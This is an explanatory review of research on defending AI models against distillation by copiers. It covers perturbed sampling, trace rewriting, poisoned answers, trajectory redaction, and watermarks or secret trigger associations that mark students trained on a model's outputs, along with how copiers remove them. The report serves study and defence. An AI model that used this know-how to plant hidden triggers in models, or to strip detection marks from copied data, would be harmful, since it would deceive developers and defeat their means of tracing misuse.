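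Ma and colleagues tested copiers who adapt to the defence. One paraphrased the traces before training, and another gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both ended up with worse student models than a copier who did neither. If most traces were only a few words long, these tests are weak evidence that the defence withstands such copiers, because there was little to paraphrase or reweight. A better test would use rewritten traces that customers could still follow.

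Trace-Guard, another 2026 method that rewrites finished traces, addresses the risk that a copier will notice the developer's changes. According to Libon and colleagues, its evaluation tested whether a copier could recognise that the text had been altered, but not whether the copier could undo the alterations. Recognition matters because the US agencies say that copiers already check their data for countermeasures. But ordinary clean-up could still remove a defence that nobody has noticed. The evaluation also assumed that a copier asks each question only once.

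### Training the defence into the teacher

Running a proxy alongside the teacher is slow, so some researchers have built the defence into the teacher. DOGe, from 2025, retrains only the model's last layer, so that its outputs differ as much as possible from what a proxy student would write. This should add almost no computation when the model runs. But the developer has to retrain the layer to change the defence's strength, and Ma and colleagues found that the text sometimes sounded unnatural. In their comparison, DOGe had lower teacher accuracy and gave weaker protection than their own method. Allouah and colleagues note that the DOGe paper includes no test against a copier who adapts.

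Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, leave the teacher's weights unchanged and add a small component, called an adapter, that adjusts the score of each possible next token. They train the adapter to move the teacher towards tokens that a slightly worsened proxy student would prefer, which resembles antidistillation sampling, and also to stay close to the teacher's original choices, although these two aims compete. The adapter is limited to tokens that are already fairly likely, to avoid the stray words and sudden changes of language that the older method produced.

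The two aims sometimes conflict, and a fixed balance between them could let one cancel the other. Dao and colleagues therefore recalculate the balance at each training step:

weight on protection = max(0, κ − overlap)

The overlap measures how far the update that preserves quality already points in the protective direction, and κ is the minimum push in that direction that the researchers want. With an illustrative κ of 1, an overlap of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.6, while an overlap of −0.5, where the two aims conflict, gives a weight of 1.5. Without this balancing, student accuracy was 42% rather than 34%, at about the same teacher accuracy.

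Once the adapter is trained, the developer can adjust its strength without retraining it. Generating a batch of answers took 25.8 seconds without any defence, 31.5 with the adapter and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, an older method. The adapter needed almost no extra memory, whereas antidistillation sampling nearly doubled peak memory use.

The adapter improved protection less than it improved speed. On GSM8K, with the teacher's accuracy at 79 to 80%, the student's accuracy averaged 47.7% under the adapter and 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. Dao and colleagues also tested a copier who discards the 20% of traces that score as least natural under the student's base model. The table shows the student's accuracy with and without this filter.

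| Teacher accuracy, approx. | Adapter, no filter | Adapter, filtered | Antidistillation sampling, no filter | Antidistillation sampling, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering barely changed the result where the teacher was still accurate, but it helped the student regain 10 points at the adapter's strongest setting. The adapter remained ahead of antidistillation sampling at the two weaker settings and fell behind at the two stronger ones. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The row at 90% matters most for a real product, and there the adapter kept the student about 3 points lower than antidistillation sampling did.

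Readable text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of those from antidistillation sampling were strictly valid, a difference too small to be conclusive. The check did not include the unaltered teacher, which also makes mistakes, so it doesn't show how many of the faults came from altering the traces.

### How the designs compare

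| Defence | What it changes | Running cost | Tests against a copier who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Token choice, using two copies of a proxy | 2.9 to 3.9 times the normal time | Several; most of the protection disappears, except for one student after RL |
| Product-of-Experts | Token choice, using one proxy | 1.6 to 2.3 times | Reweighting; a small advantage remains |
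| Trace rewriting | The finished reasoning | One extra model call per answer | Paraphrasing and reweighting; protection held, but most published traces were nearly empty |
| DOGe | The teacher's last layer | Probably almost none | None |
| Trace-Guard | The finished reasoning | One rewriting step per answer | Whether a copier can recognise the defence |
| Conflict-aware adapters | Token scores, using a trained add-on | 1.2 times | Filtering; partial recovery at strong settings |

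The running costs measured for the methods with a proxy may be higher than a large company would pay, because the proxy in these tests was nearly half the size of the teacher. The same proxy would add proportionally less to the cost of running a much larger teacher. But it is unknown whether such a small proxy could predict what would harm the large student that a serious copier would train.

### What is left to alter in a coding session

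These defences mostly protect a visible reasoning trace, which the leading developers already hide. Trace rewriting leaves the final answer untouched, and in a coding session the final answer is the code edit, so the method would have little text to alter. Methods that change token choices could alter the edit, but the customer would then receive the altered code.

A maths explanation can still make sense with an odd word or two in it, but the same change may stop a program from working. Errors also accumulate over a session. If altered sampling caused a mistake in 1% of steps (an invented figure), about a third of 40-step sessions would contain at least one. The assistant might notice and fix many of these mistakes, but the customer would pay for the extra steps.

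Code may also offer fewer opportunities to alter answers. Once a programmer has chosen a function's name and inputs, much of what follows is predictable, and the prefill experiments showed that perturbation has less effect when the teacher model gives one continuation a high probability. Where several solutions work equally well, the developer has more freedom to choose among them, but would need to know which one a student model would learn least from.

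Someone copying a coding assistant can also run tests on the code it writes. Dao and colleagues say they did not try attacks that use a verifier, a program that checks answers. Checking answers achieved little in the mathematics experiments because the damage was in the reasoning. Tests of code check the same text that the student model will learn from, so they should catch more of the damage, but they would miss changes that leave the program working.

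A developer could avoid most of the harm to customers by altering only the answers it gives to suspected copiers, as the joint advisory by the US agencies recommends. It could then alter those answers much more heavily, and the copier might waste money on training before noticing. But this would rely on the same detectors that developers use to decide which accounts to ban. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than wrongful bans, which customers notice and can appeal. A customer mistakenly given deliberately worse code may put it into a working product without ever finding out.

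## Can code itself be protected from use as training data?

A programmer who asks an assistant to fix a bug needs complete, working code, which is also a good training example. In the broadest published test on code, nine defence settings left the student model's score almost unchanged. But that test used short exercises, most of which the student could probably solve before training. Student models have much more to gain from copying repairs to whole repositories, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison on those repairs. The assistant's developers have more freedom to hide the steps that led to the code than to change the code itself, although programmers use those steps to check the assistant's work.

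### Tests work for copiers too

As an invented example, suppose a developer put mistakes into 300 of every 1,000 coding answers, and the copier's tests caught 90% of them. The copier would keep 700 good answers and 30 bad ones, so about 4% of the training data would be faulty. The copier could ask again to replace the discarded answers. Honest customers with good tests would also catch most of the mistakes, but they would have paid for code that didn't work.

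An experiment in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) suggests how much this check matters. A student model scored 47.9% on a benchmark of command-line tasks before training, 53.9% after training on a teacher model's successful sessions, and 46.8% after training on failed ones, so the failed sessions were useless or slightly harmful. A developer that could fill a copier's data with failures would protect its model well, but only if the copier didn't notice them.

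People copying AI models were already checking the code they collected before there were coding agents to copy. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) copied single skills, such as translating code between programming languages, from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They used a set of rules to filter out poor answers and trained two much smaller models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, on the rest. On these narrow tasks, the copies scored about 10% higher on average than the original. This doesn't mean that they were better at programming in general, because they were specialised models compared with a general one.

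### Nine defence settings, one student

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reports the most systematic test of defences on code. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 that asked for a Python function, and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang then altered the saved answers in nine ways and trained a separate student on each version.

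There were three kinds of defence. Paraphrasing used a second model to reword the answers, at three strengths. Poisoning replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with ones from the teacher that were meant to be wrong. The third kind limited what the copier received, either by removing the working and comments or by cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang used two measures. Distillation effectiveness describes how well the student does despite the defence:

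effectiveness = score of student trained on defended answers / score of student trained on undefended answers

A value of 1 means that the defence made no difference, and lower values mean better protection. Distillation cost describes the damage to honest users:

cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

The table shows the students' scores on MATH-500 (mathematics), HumanEval+ (the 164 HumanEval problems with extra tests) and MT-Bench (conversation, marked out of 10). The last two columns show how much users lose, where 0 means they lose nothing.

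| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation | Cost, mathematics | Cost, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | | |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | About 0 | 9.3% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0 | 9.9% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 5% poison | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0 |
| 15% poison | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% |
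| 30% poison | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0 |

On code, the lowest effectiveness was 0.973 (89.0 / 91.5). The best and worst students differed by only eight problems out of 164, and stronger defences did not consistently lower the score. The student trained with 30% poison did better than the one trained on clean answers. Differences this small are probably due to chance.

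Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off. It raised the number of coding problems the teacher failed from 2 to between 17 and 21, because the rewording sometimes broke the program's logic or its handling of unusual inputs. The copier's student solved at most two fewer problems. A developer could reword code more safely with software that only renames variables or changes the layout, but a copier could undo much of that with similar software.

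### Two defences that may have misfired

The poisoning result is weaker evidence than it appears, as Jiang notes that the "deliberately wrong" code often still passed the tests. If every poisoned answer had been wrong, poisoning 30% of answers would have lowered the teacher's score for users by about 30%. In mathematics the score fell by 23.5%, so most of the poisoned answers were wrong. On code it fell by 1.2%, or two problems, when it should have fallen by about 49.

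If the training answers were similar, the 30% setting put fewer than 40 faulty programs among the 3,000 coding examples. The student is unlikely to have learned much from so few mistakes. Better poison might do more harm, but the copier's tests would also catch it more easily, and honest users would receive more broken code.

Removing the working produced the only large effect in the test, cutting the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Jiang concludes that students need to see the steps to learn mathematics, and the other mathematics experiments support this. But the same defence also cut the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd because, in the procedure Jiang describes, the teacher solves the problem before the defence deletes everything except the final answer, so a correct answer should still be correct.

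The deletion may therefore have removed or damaged many of the answers too. In that case, the student model was trained partly on unusable data, and the result exaggerates the benefit of hiding the working. The 7.4% drop on code also suggests this, since removing comments from a program shouldn't stop it from running.

### How much did the student have left to learn?

A defence can do little against a student that already writes good code, because that student gains little from copying. Jiang gives no code score for the student before training. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives the closest figure, a score of 84.1% on HumanEval+ for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a version of the same size trained specially for programming. The general-purpose student probably started somewhat lower, but may still have been able to solve most of the problems.

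This matters because Jiang's effectiveness measure uses the student's final score and ignores where it started. Suppose the student could already solve 82% of the problems (an invented figure). A perfect defence, which removed all the benefit of copying, would still leave it at 82%, for an effectiveness of 0.90. A better measure would be

share of gain lost = (undefended score − defended score) / (undefended score − score before training)

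By this measure, the drop from 91.5% to 89.0% would be a loss of 26% of the gain. If the student had started at 88%, the loss would be 71%. The differences were too small for either percentage to be reliable, but they show that an effectiveness close to 1 doesn't rule out a useful defence.

At least one defence has partly worked on code. Diao and colleagues found that shared random seeds removed 44% of the gain for a student model that had more left to learn.

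Jiang's scores are also surprisingly high. The undefended student, with 7 billion parameters, beat the 87.2% that the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives for a specialised model with 32 billion. More lenient scoring or training prompts that resembled the test problems could explain this, and either would make the scores harder to compare with other published results. High scores also make a defence's effect harder to see.

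The student and teacher came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier. Jiang also tested only the simplest kind of copier, and argues that a defence that fails against it will fail against better ones. That reasoning is fair when applied to paraphrasing and length limits, but the test provides little evidence about whether poison that works against a simple copier would also work against a better one.

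Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because it contains its own reasoning. This makes sense for a short exercise. A function that counts the pages in a catalogue shows the division, the rounding and the check for an empty list, so a student can learn the method from the code alone. But a one-line fix in a large repository, like the one in the auth.ts example, doesn't show how the assistant found the line.

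### Real repositories leave more to copy

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 87.2% on the short exercises in HumanEval+, but only 9.0% on the real repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The kind of test that Jiang used therefore doesn't measure most of what a student could learn about repairing software.

Student models can improve a lot from a small number of trajectories. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites SWE-Gym, an earlier project in which fewer than 500 successful trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 14 points. Other projects with more varied tasks reached scores of 40.2% and 51%. At 40 exchanges each, 500 trajectories would take 20,000 exchanges, about as many as 23 accounts sent in a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign.

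Closed models can supply the coding sessions used as training data. *SWE-Next* trained its student models on 3,700 selected sessions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Someone copying a coding assistant would want to do the same with newer models.

A session's usefulness as training data depends on more than whether it passes the tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compared several ways of preparing sessions to train the same student model. With the same amount of data, its own method beat the usual one, which keeps every session that passes the tests, by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Its method takes more computing time, but spending that extra time on four times as many ordinary sessions did not close the gap. *SWE-Prime* (2026) likewise trains on selected parts of successful sessions instead of every step.

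This leaves developers a limited defence. If an assistant took a clumsier route to a correct fix, the fix would still pass the copier's tests, but the student model would learn to work less efficiently. However, customers would wait longer and pay for the extra steps. A copier could also find such sessions and cut out the wasted steps, as these projects already do with ordinary data. No published experiment has tried this defence on coding agents.

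### Hiding the procedure and keeping the record

Another approach is to leave the code alone and remove reusable know-how from the record of how the agent worked. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, designed a system for companies that give agents private skills, meaning instructions and scripts that contain their own formulas, thresholds and checks. Such a company may want to publish an agent's trajectories so that people can see what it did, without giving the skills away. The system works as follows:

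1. A language model reads the task and the private skill, and lists the details to protect.
2. A person merges duplicates in the list.
3. Another model rewrites the agent's steps, replacing the protected details with general descriptions. It keeps the order of the steps, the evidence of tool use and the final answer.
4. Software rejects the new version if its format is wrong or the final answer has changed.

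For example, the original record might be "Retry the payment after 2, 8 and 32 seconds, then flag the account for review," and the public version might be "Retry the payment with increasing delays, then escalate." If a command contains protected code, the rewriter replaces that part with generic code that still runs.

Xu and colleagues tested whether other agents could learn the skills from these records. Their benchmark has 75 long tasks in seven fields, each with automatic checks. Without any help, agents using six commercial models passed 68.0% of the checks on average. With the private skills, they passed 76.5%. The researchers then gave the agents material from the trajectories and measured how much of this advantage they recovered:

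transfer = (score with trajectories − score without help) / (score with skills − score without help)

| Material given to the agent | Original trajectories | Transfer | Redacted trajectories | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written from the trajectories | 73.5% | 65% | 67.5% | −6% |
| Instructions revised over several rounds | 73.7% | 67% | 66.3% | −20% |
| The most relevant trajectories as examples | 71.8% | 45% | 65.5% | −29% |

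The original trajectories exposed about half to two-thirds of the skills' value. With the redacted versions, the agents did slightly worse than with no help, perhaps because the vague descriptions misled them.

Redaction worked less well in some cases than on average. On the 17 hardest tasks, instructions written from the original trajectories added 6.5 points, and instructions written from the redacted ones still added 4.8. Giving an agent more examples also helped. With eight redacted trajectories, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52.5% of the tasks, compared with 49.8% without help and 57.5% with eight original ones. Redaction left 29.4% of the protected details in place, which may explain why the redacted trajectories were still useful.

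### Why redaction is harder for a coding assistant

Only 9 of the 75 tasks involved software or security. The main experiments also tested a different kind of copying, in which an existing model reads the trajectories or instructions based on them. Xu and colleagues did train two small models on trajectories, but only to see whether hidden marks carried over to them. Their results therefore don't show how much redaction would weaken a student model trained to repair software.

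Redaction also worked much better when the rewriter had a list of the details to protect. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, transfer for instructions written from the trajectories was 52% after general rewriting without the list and −37% after rewriting with it. A company can list the formulas in its private skill, but a coding assistant's ability to find bugs is mostly in the model's weights, and no document lists the steps in a session that would be most useful to a copier.

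The biggest obstacle to redaction is that the harness on the customer's computer needs the real commands and edits. Replacing a bug fix with generic code would leave the bug in place. Redaction is better suited to agents that run on the developer's servers, or to records a company publishes after the work is done.

Redaction also made the records less useful to honest readers. Two people read 50 redacted trajectories and scored how well they could follow the agent's work, giving an average of 6.5 out of 10. A score of 7 to 8 meant that the workflow was clear but some details were missing, while 5 to 6 meant that a reader could roughly see what the agent had done but could not locate specific errors. They didn't score the original trajectories, so it is unclear how much redaction lowered the score.

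### What could a developer leave out?

Token probabilities are the easiest thing to withhold, because a programmer reviewing a bug fix has little use for them. *SWE-OPD* (2026) had student models attempt coding tasks while a teacher model scored the tokens they wrote. The students improved on three versions of SWE-bench, even though the training kept their failed attempts. The method also worked when the teacher and student came from different model families. A copier who had these scores would depend less on tests.

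Withholding the scores doesn't prevent every form of interactive teaching. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) used a method based on DAgger, an older technique in which the teacher shows what it would do in situations the student has reached. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 points more than it did with a method like the one in *SWE-OPD*. In its original form, DAgger needs only the teacher's actions, which a coding assistant has to provide.

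Explanations are harder to remove without hurting users. A programmer can read a ten-line function without one, but may need one to understand why a change to the login code also touches the payment system. In Jiang's test, removing explanations made no visible difference to the student model's code, and Li and colleagues found that asking the teacher model for step-by-step reasoning clearly helped only when the task was to write new code. But Anthropic's experiment on SWE-bench Verified shows that detailed reasoning can matter more in real repairs.

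Failed attempts can be useful to both the student and the programmer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that a student can learn how to recover from a mistake when it is kept together with its correction, which it can't learn from flawless sessions alone. Suppose the assistant in the auth.ts session first extended the login period, saw the tests fail again and undid the change. A student could learn to test an idea and abandon it if it fails. The programmer could learn that the obvious fix had already been tried, and could check that the assistant had removed every trace of it.

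A developer can hide failed attempts and other intermediate steps if the agent runs on its own servers and returns only a proposed change. The copier would then get only the task and the finished edit. Public repositories already contain huge numbers of bug fixes written by people, so finished edits may be much less useful to a copier than full sessions. No published test seems to have measured the difference for a commercial assistant.

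Programmers could review small changes made this way if they also got the test results and a short explanation. For a large change, they would need to know which files the assistant had checked, which tests it had skipped and what it had assumed, or they would have to repeat some of its work. They would also have to let the assistant's developer run their private code on its servers, which some companies won't allow.

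## Can a developer show afterwards that a rival trained on its outputs?

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to detect it by putting a hidden statistical mark in its outputs, which a model trained on them picks up. This works fairly well for ordinary prose, where researchers have found the mark in a model even when only 5% of its training text carried it. Code is harder to mark because it allows less choice of words, and renaming a program's variables weakens the mark. The developers identified the companies behind the 2026 campaigns from account data, and no developer appears to have reported finding a mark in a rival's model.

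### Counting favoured tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the text watermark on which most later ones build:

1. Before the model picks a token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list might hold a quarter of all tokens.
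3. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by the same factor, rescales the results and picks a token as usual.
4. To test a text later, the developer rebuilds the lists with the key and counts the green tokens.

The lists change with each preceding token, so the text has no obvious favourite words. A writer without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that:

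z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In one example from the paper, a marked passage had 36 tokens and γ was 0.25, so the expected number of green tokens by chance was 9. The passage had 28, which gives a z-score of about 7.3. That many would occur by chance in less than one in ten billion passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a z-score threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

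### How a student inherits the mark

Suppose the green list after the word "page" includes "count" but not "total". A marked teacher will write "page count" more often than it otherwise would, and the distillation loss pushes the student to do the same. The student learns thousands of small preferences like this one rather than the rule behind the lists. Each preference is tied to words the student saw in training, so the developer has to test the student on similar text.

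In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 14 million tokens of questions and answers from another Llama model. They varied the share of watermarked text and looked for a p-value below 0.00001, meaning that a model never trained on watermarked text would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a strong result.

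| What the developer has | Marked share that was enough |
|---|---|
| The student's weights and a record of the outputs the copier used | 1% |
| Only the student's answers, and the same record | 1% |
| The student's weights, but no record | 5% |
| Only the student's answers, and no record | 10% |

A developer is unlikely to have the record if the rival hid behind a proxy network. But it may have the weights of the rival's model, since some companies publish them, as Alibaba has for many Qwen models. With the weights, the developer can run its own marked text through the model and read the probability of each next token. Without them, Sander and colleagues needed roughly 10,000 queries, which a rival could notice and block.

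The test also has to exclude phrases that the student repeats from a marked prompt. When Sander and colleagues left this step out, the test on answers alone falsely detected marks in students that had never been trained on marked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Leaving it out could therefore produce seemingly strong evidence against an innocent company.

Further training weakens the mark but doesn't necessarily remove it. With 10% of the data marked, a second round of training on human-written conversations raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) likewise found that the z-score fell in models trained on marked text but stayed above 4.

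### Why code is hard to mark

Much of a program is predictable, which weakens a watermark just as it weakens output perturbation. If the model gives the next token a probability of 99.9%, multiplying the green tokens' probabilities by 7.4, a typical setting, and rescaling leaves that token above 99% even if it isn't green. The model almost always writes the same token whichever list it is on, so the token provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

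Where the model does have a choice, the mark may make a bug more likely. In the earlier example, the correct minus sign had a probability of 60% and the closing bracket 30%. If only the bracket is green, the same setting raises the bracket's probability to 76% and cuts the minus sign's to 21%.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, proposed SWEET, a method that marks only the tokens for which the model's prediction is uncertain. They compared it with the ordinary green-list mark on three sets of Python problems, using settings that reduced the number of correct solutions by at most about a tenth. The false-positive rate on human-written code was below 5%.

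| Benchmark | Correct without a mark | Ordinary mark: correct | Ordinary mark: detected | SWEET: correct | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |

A stronger ordinary watermark raised detection on DS-1000 to 79%, but the share of correct solutions fell to 8.6%. SWEET is clearly better, although it still reduced the number of correct solutions by about a tenth on two of the three benchmarks. The low detection rates matter less because these programs were very short (human-written solutions averaged 57 tokens) and a developer testing a rival could pool thousands of them.

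Removal is a bigger problem. Variable names are among the few parts of a program the model can choose freely, so they carry much of the mark. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable, SWEET's AUC, which measures how well a test separates marked from unmarked code, fell to about 80 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *RoCoMark* (2026) found the same weakness in all four methods it compared, including its own, and Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, found that deleting comments greatly weakened existing marks. *SynMark* (2026) ties its mark to what the code does instead of how it is written, which helped the mark survive renaming, though renaming still had some effect.

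A copier can also have a language model rewrite the code. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), 32.8% of marked programs were still detectable after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them, mainly because the model kept some variable names. Stronger models changed the names and structure throughout. Rewriting a whole dataset costs money and breaks some programs, but a copier who already runs tests can discard the broken ones.

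### Marks designed to be learned

The tests on code looked for marks in programs, not in students trained on them. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a mark for students. It uses the idea behind antidistillation sampling, but instead of favouring tokens that make a student worse, it favours tokens that teach the student to prefer green ones. For each candidate token, a small proxy model supplies a probability q, and the token's score is

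Δ = q × (g − L)

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. As in antidistillation sampling, the developer then multiplies the teacher's probability by e^(λΔ). A green token that the proxy considers plausible gets a large push, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets almost none. The ordinary mark pushes both equally, which is how odd words get into the text.

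To test their method on code, Xu, Robey and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter teacher model solve 674 short Python problems, then trained two 3-billion-parameter student models on the solutions. For the same loss of correctness, their method left a stronger mark than the ordinary method. This advantage disappeared when the developer had the copier's exact training data, but developers rarely have that data in practice.

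The detection rates come only from tests on school mathematics, with 100 student models trained on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic case, the developer saw only the student's answers and had used a proxy from another model family. The new method detected 55% of the marked students and the ordinary mark detected 24%, and neither flagged any unmarked students. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

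The mark roughly tripled the teacher's error rate. The marked teacher answered 67% of the questions correctly, whereas the same model without a mark scored about 89% in tests by Ma and colleagues.

A weaker mark needs more samples. Xu, Robey and colleagues prove that the p-value is at most

p = e^(−2n(s − γ)²)

where n is the number of distinct contexts tested and s is the student's average probability of choosing a green token. If half of all tokens are green and the student chooses them 51% of the time, 10,000 contexts give a p-value of 0.14, which proves nothing. With 100,000 contexts, it is about two in a billion.

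To spare ordinary customers, the developer could mark only the answers it sends to suspected copiers. The student would then learn from a mix of marked and unmarked text, and in the experiments the evidence weakened as the marked share fell. At the lowest shares neither method worked well, even when the marking was strong enough to cut the teacher's accuracy to about half.

### Planting a secret association

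Ma and colleagues, who also rewrite reasoning traces to weaken students, used a secret trigger instead of token statistics. Their rewriting model inserted a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the teacher's traces. The developer later gives the suspect model the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. The table gives the results of 100 trials per student on school mathematics.

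| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

This method takes far fewer queries than counting green tokens, and it did not reduce the teacher's accuracy. False alarms also matter. With 20 queries, an older method based on swapping synonyms detected every copied model, but it also flagged at least 99% of the models that had copied nothing.

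The association also survived attempts to remove it. Paraphrasing the traces made it easier to detect, and deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign did not remove it. Both attempts made the student worse at mathematics. However, the copiers in these tests did not know the secret statement.

This mark would be hard to use in a coding assistant. Ma and colleagues placed it in reasoning traces, which the leading developers hide. If it were placed in a program instead, "trigger = target" would be an unused variable. Standard code checkers flag unused variables, and a copier could delete them without affecting the program.

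### Marks in what an agent does

A coding agent also chooses which commands to run, and renaming variables doesn't change those choices. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, added a harmless action to 5% of the trajectories in a training set and a key phrase to their prompts, which was "It is a thorny Issue" in software tasks. One version of the mark added a command such as printing the current folder, and the other listed the folder's contents after the agent created a file. A student trained on this data should perform the extra action more often when the prompt contains the phrase.

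With one task run eight times with the phrase and eight times without it, a 7-billion-parameter student gave these results:

| Added action | AUC | AUC after the copier paraphrased the data | Issues solved by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the workspace | 88 | 95 | 12.3% |
| Checking a new file | 94 | 56 | 12.7% |

A student trained on unmarked trajectories solved 13.0% of the issues, so the marks did little or no harm. Paraphrasing almost erased the file check but not the workspace command. Smaller students, with 3 billion parameters, barely learned either mark. In a separate test on web search, further training on clean trajectories had little effect until they amounted to about 60% of the original data.

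Xu, He and Fung's *REDACT* system put similar marks in up to 30% of the eligible trajectories. Marks that did not depend on earlier events in the session appeared in 94 to 100% of the students' runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. Marks that depended on a tool result or an error appeared in only 16 to 32%, with no false alarms. The false-alarm rates were measured on the original models before training, so they don't measure how often the test would flag a student that had learned similar habits from a different agent.

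These marks suit a published dataset better than a commercial assistant. The key phrase has to be in the training prompts, but a copier writes those prompts and keeps a copy of them. Every added command would also take customers a little time and cost them a little money.

An, Park and colleagues (2026) instead create a detectable pattern by influencing the order of an agent's actions. Their method, described in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, can detect the pattern even in a damaged or incomplete record. This helps to show which agent produced a trajectory, for example if a reseller offers it for sale, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the trajectory would inherit the pattern. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that someone with enough trajectories might work out which actions a watermark favours. They could then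 forge it, which would give an accused company grounds to dispute the evidence.

None of these experiments put the marked student through RL, which a serious copier would probably use. RL that rewards short solutions might remove a pointless command, but it would be less likely to remove an association that never comes up in normal use.

### Weaker signs of copying

Sometimes a model's output identifies it as another company's product. This suggests that its training data included text identifying an assistant as that product, but doesn't show how the company got that text. People post conversations with assistants on the public web, where any company's data collection can pick them up. Sander and colleagues point out that a company can also buy ChatGPT's output without knowing, because crowd workers have used ChatGPT to do their paid tasks.

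When a suspected model is asked its name, the answer may come from a different model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly relayed some customers' requests to Claude, so a reply that gives the name "Claude" could be from Claude itself. A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on a rival's outputs, because a copier can easily delete the rival's name from the training data.

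Similar code is weak evidence too, because two good models often write the same short function independently. Xu, Robey and colleagues note that models sometimes complete passages they never trained on and sometimes fail to reproduce ones they did train on.

Watermarks are stronger evidence, but they don't rule out innocent contamination either. If an assistant marked everything it wrote, its customers would publish marked code, and other companies would train on it. A developer could reduce this problem by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects of copying. Finding that key's watermark in a rival's model would link the model to those accounts' outputs, although the rival might have bought the transcripts from a reseller.

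Proof that a rival trained on a developer's outputs could support a claim that the rival broke the terms of service, or help a government decide on sanctions. It would be less useful for a trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that ordinary outputs are hardly secret when anyone with an account can get them. Sokhansanj considers computer fraud law more promising if the rival used false accounts to get around a ban, but the developer would have to prove that from its account records.
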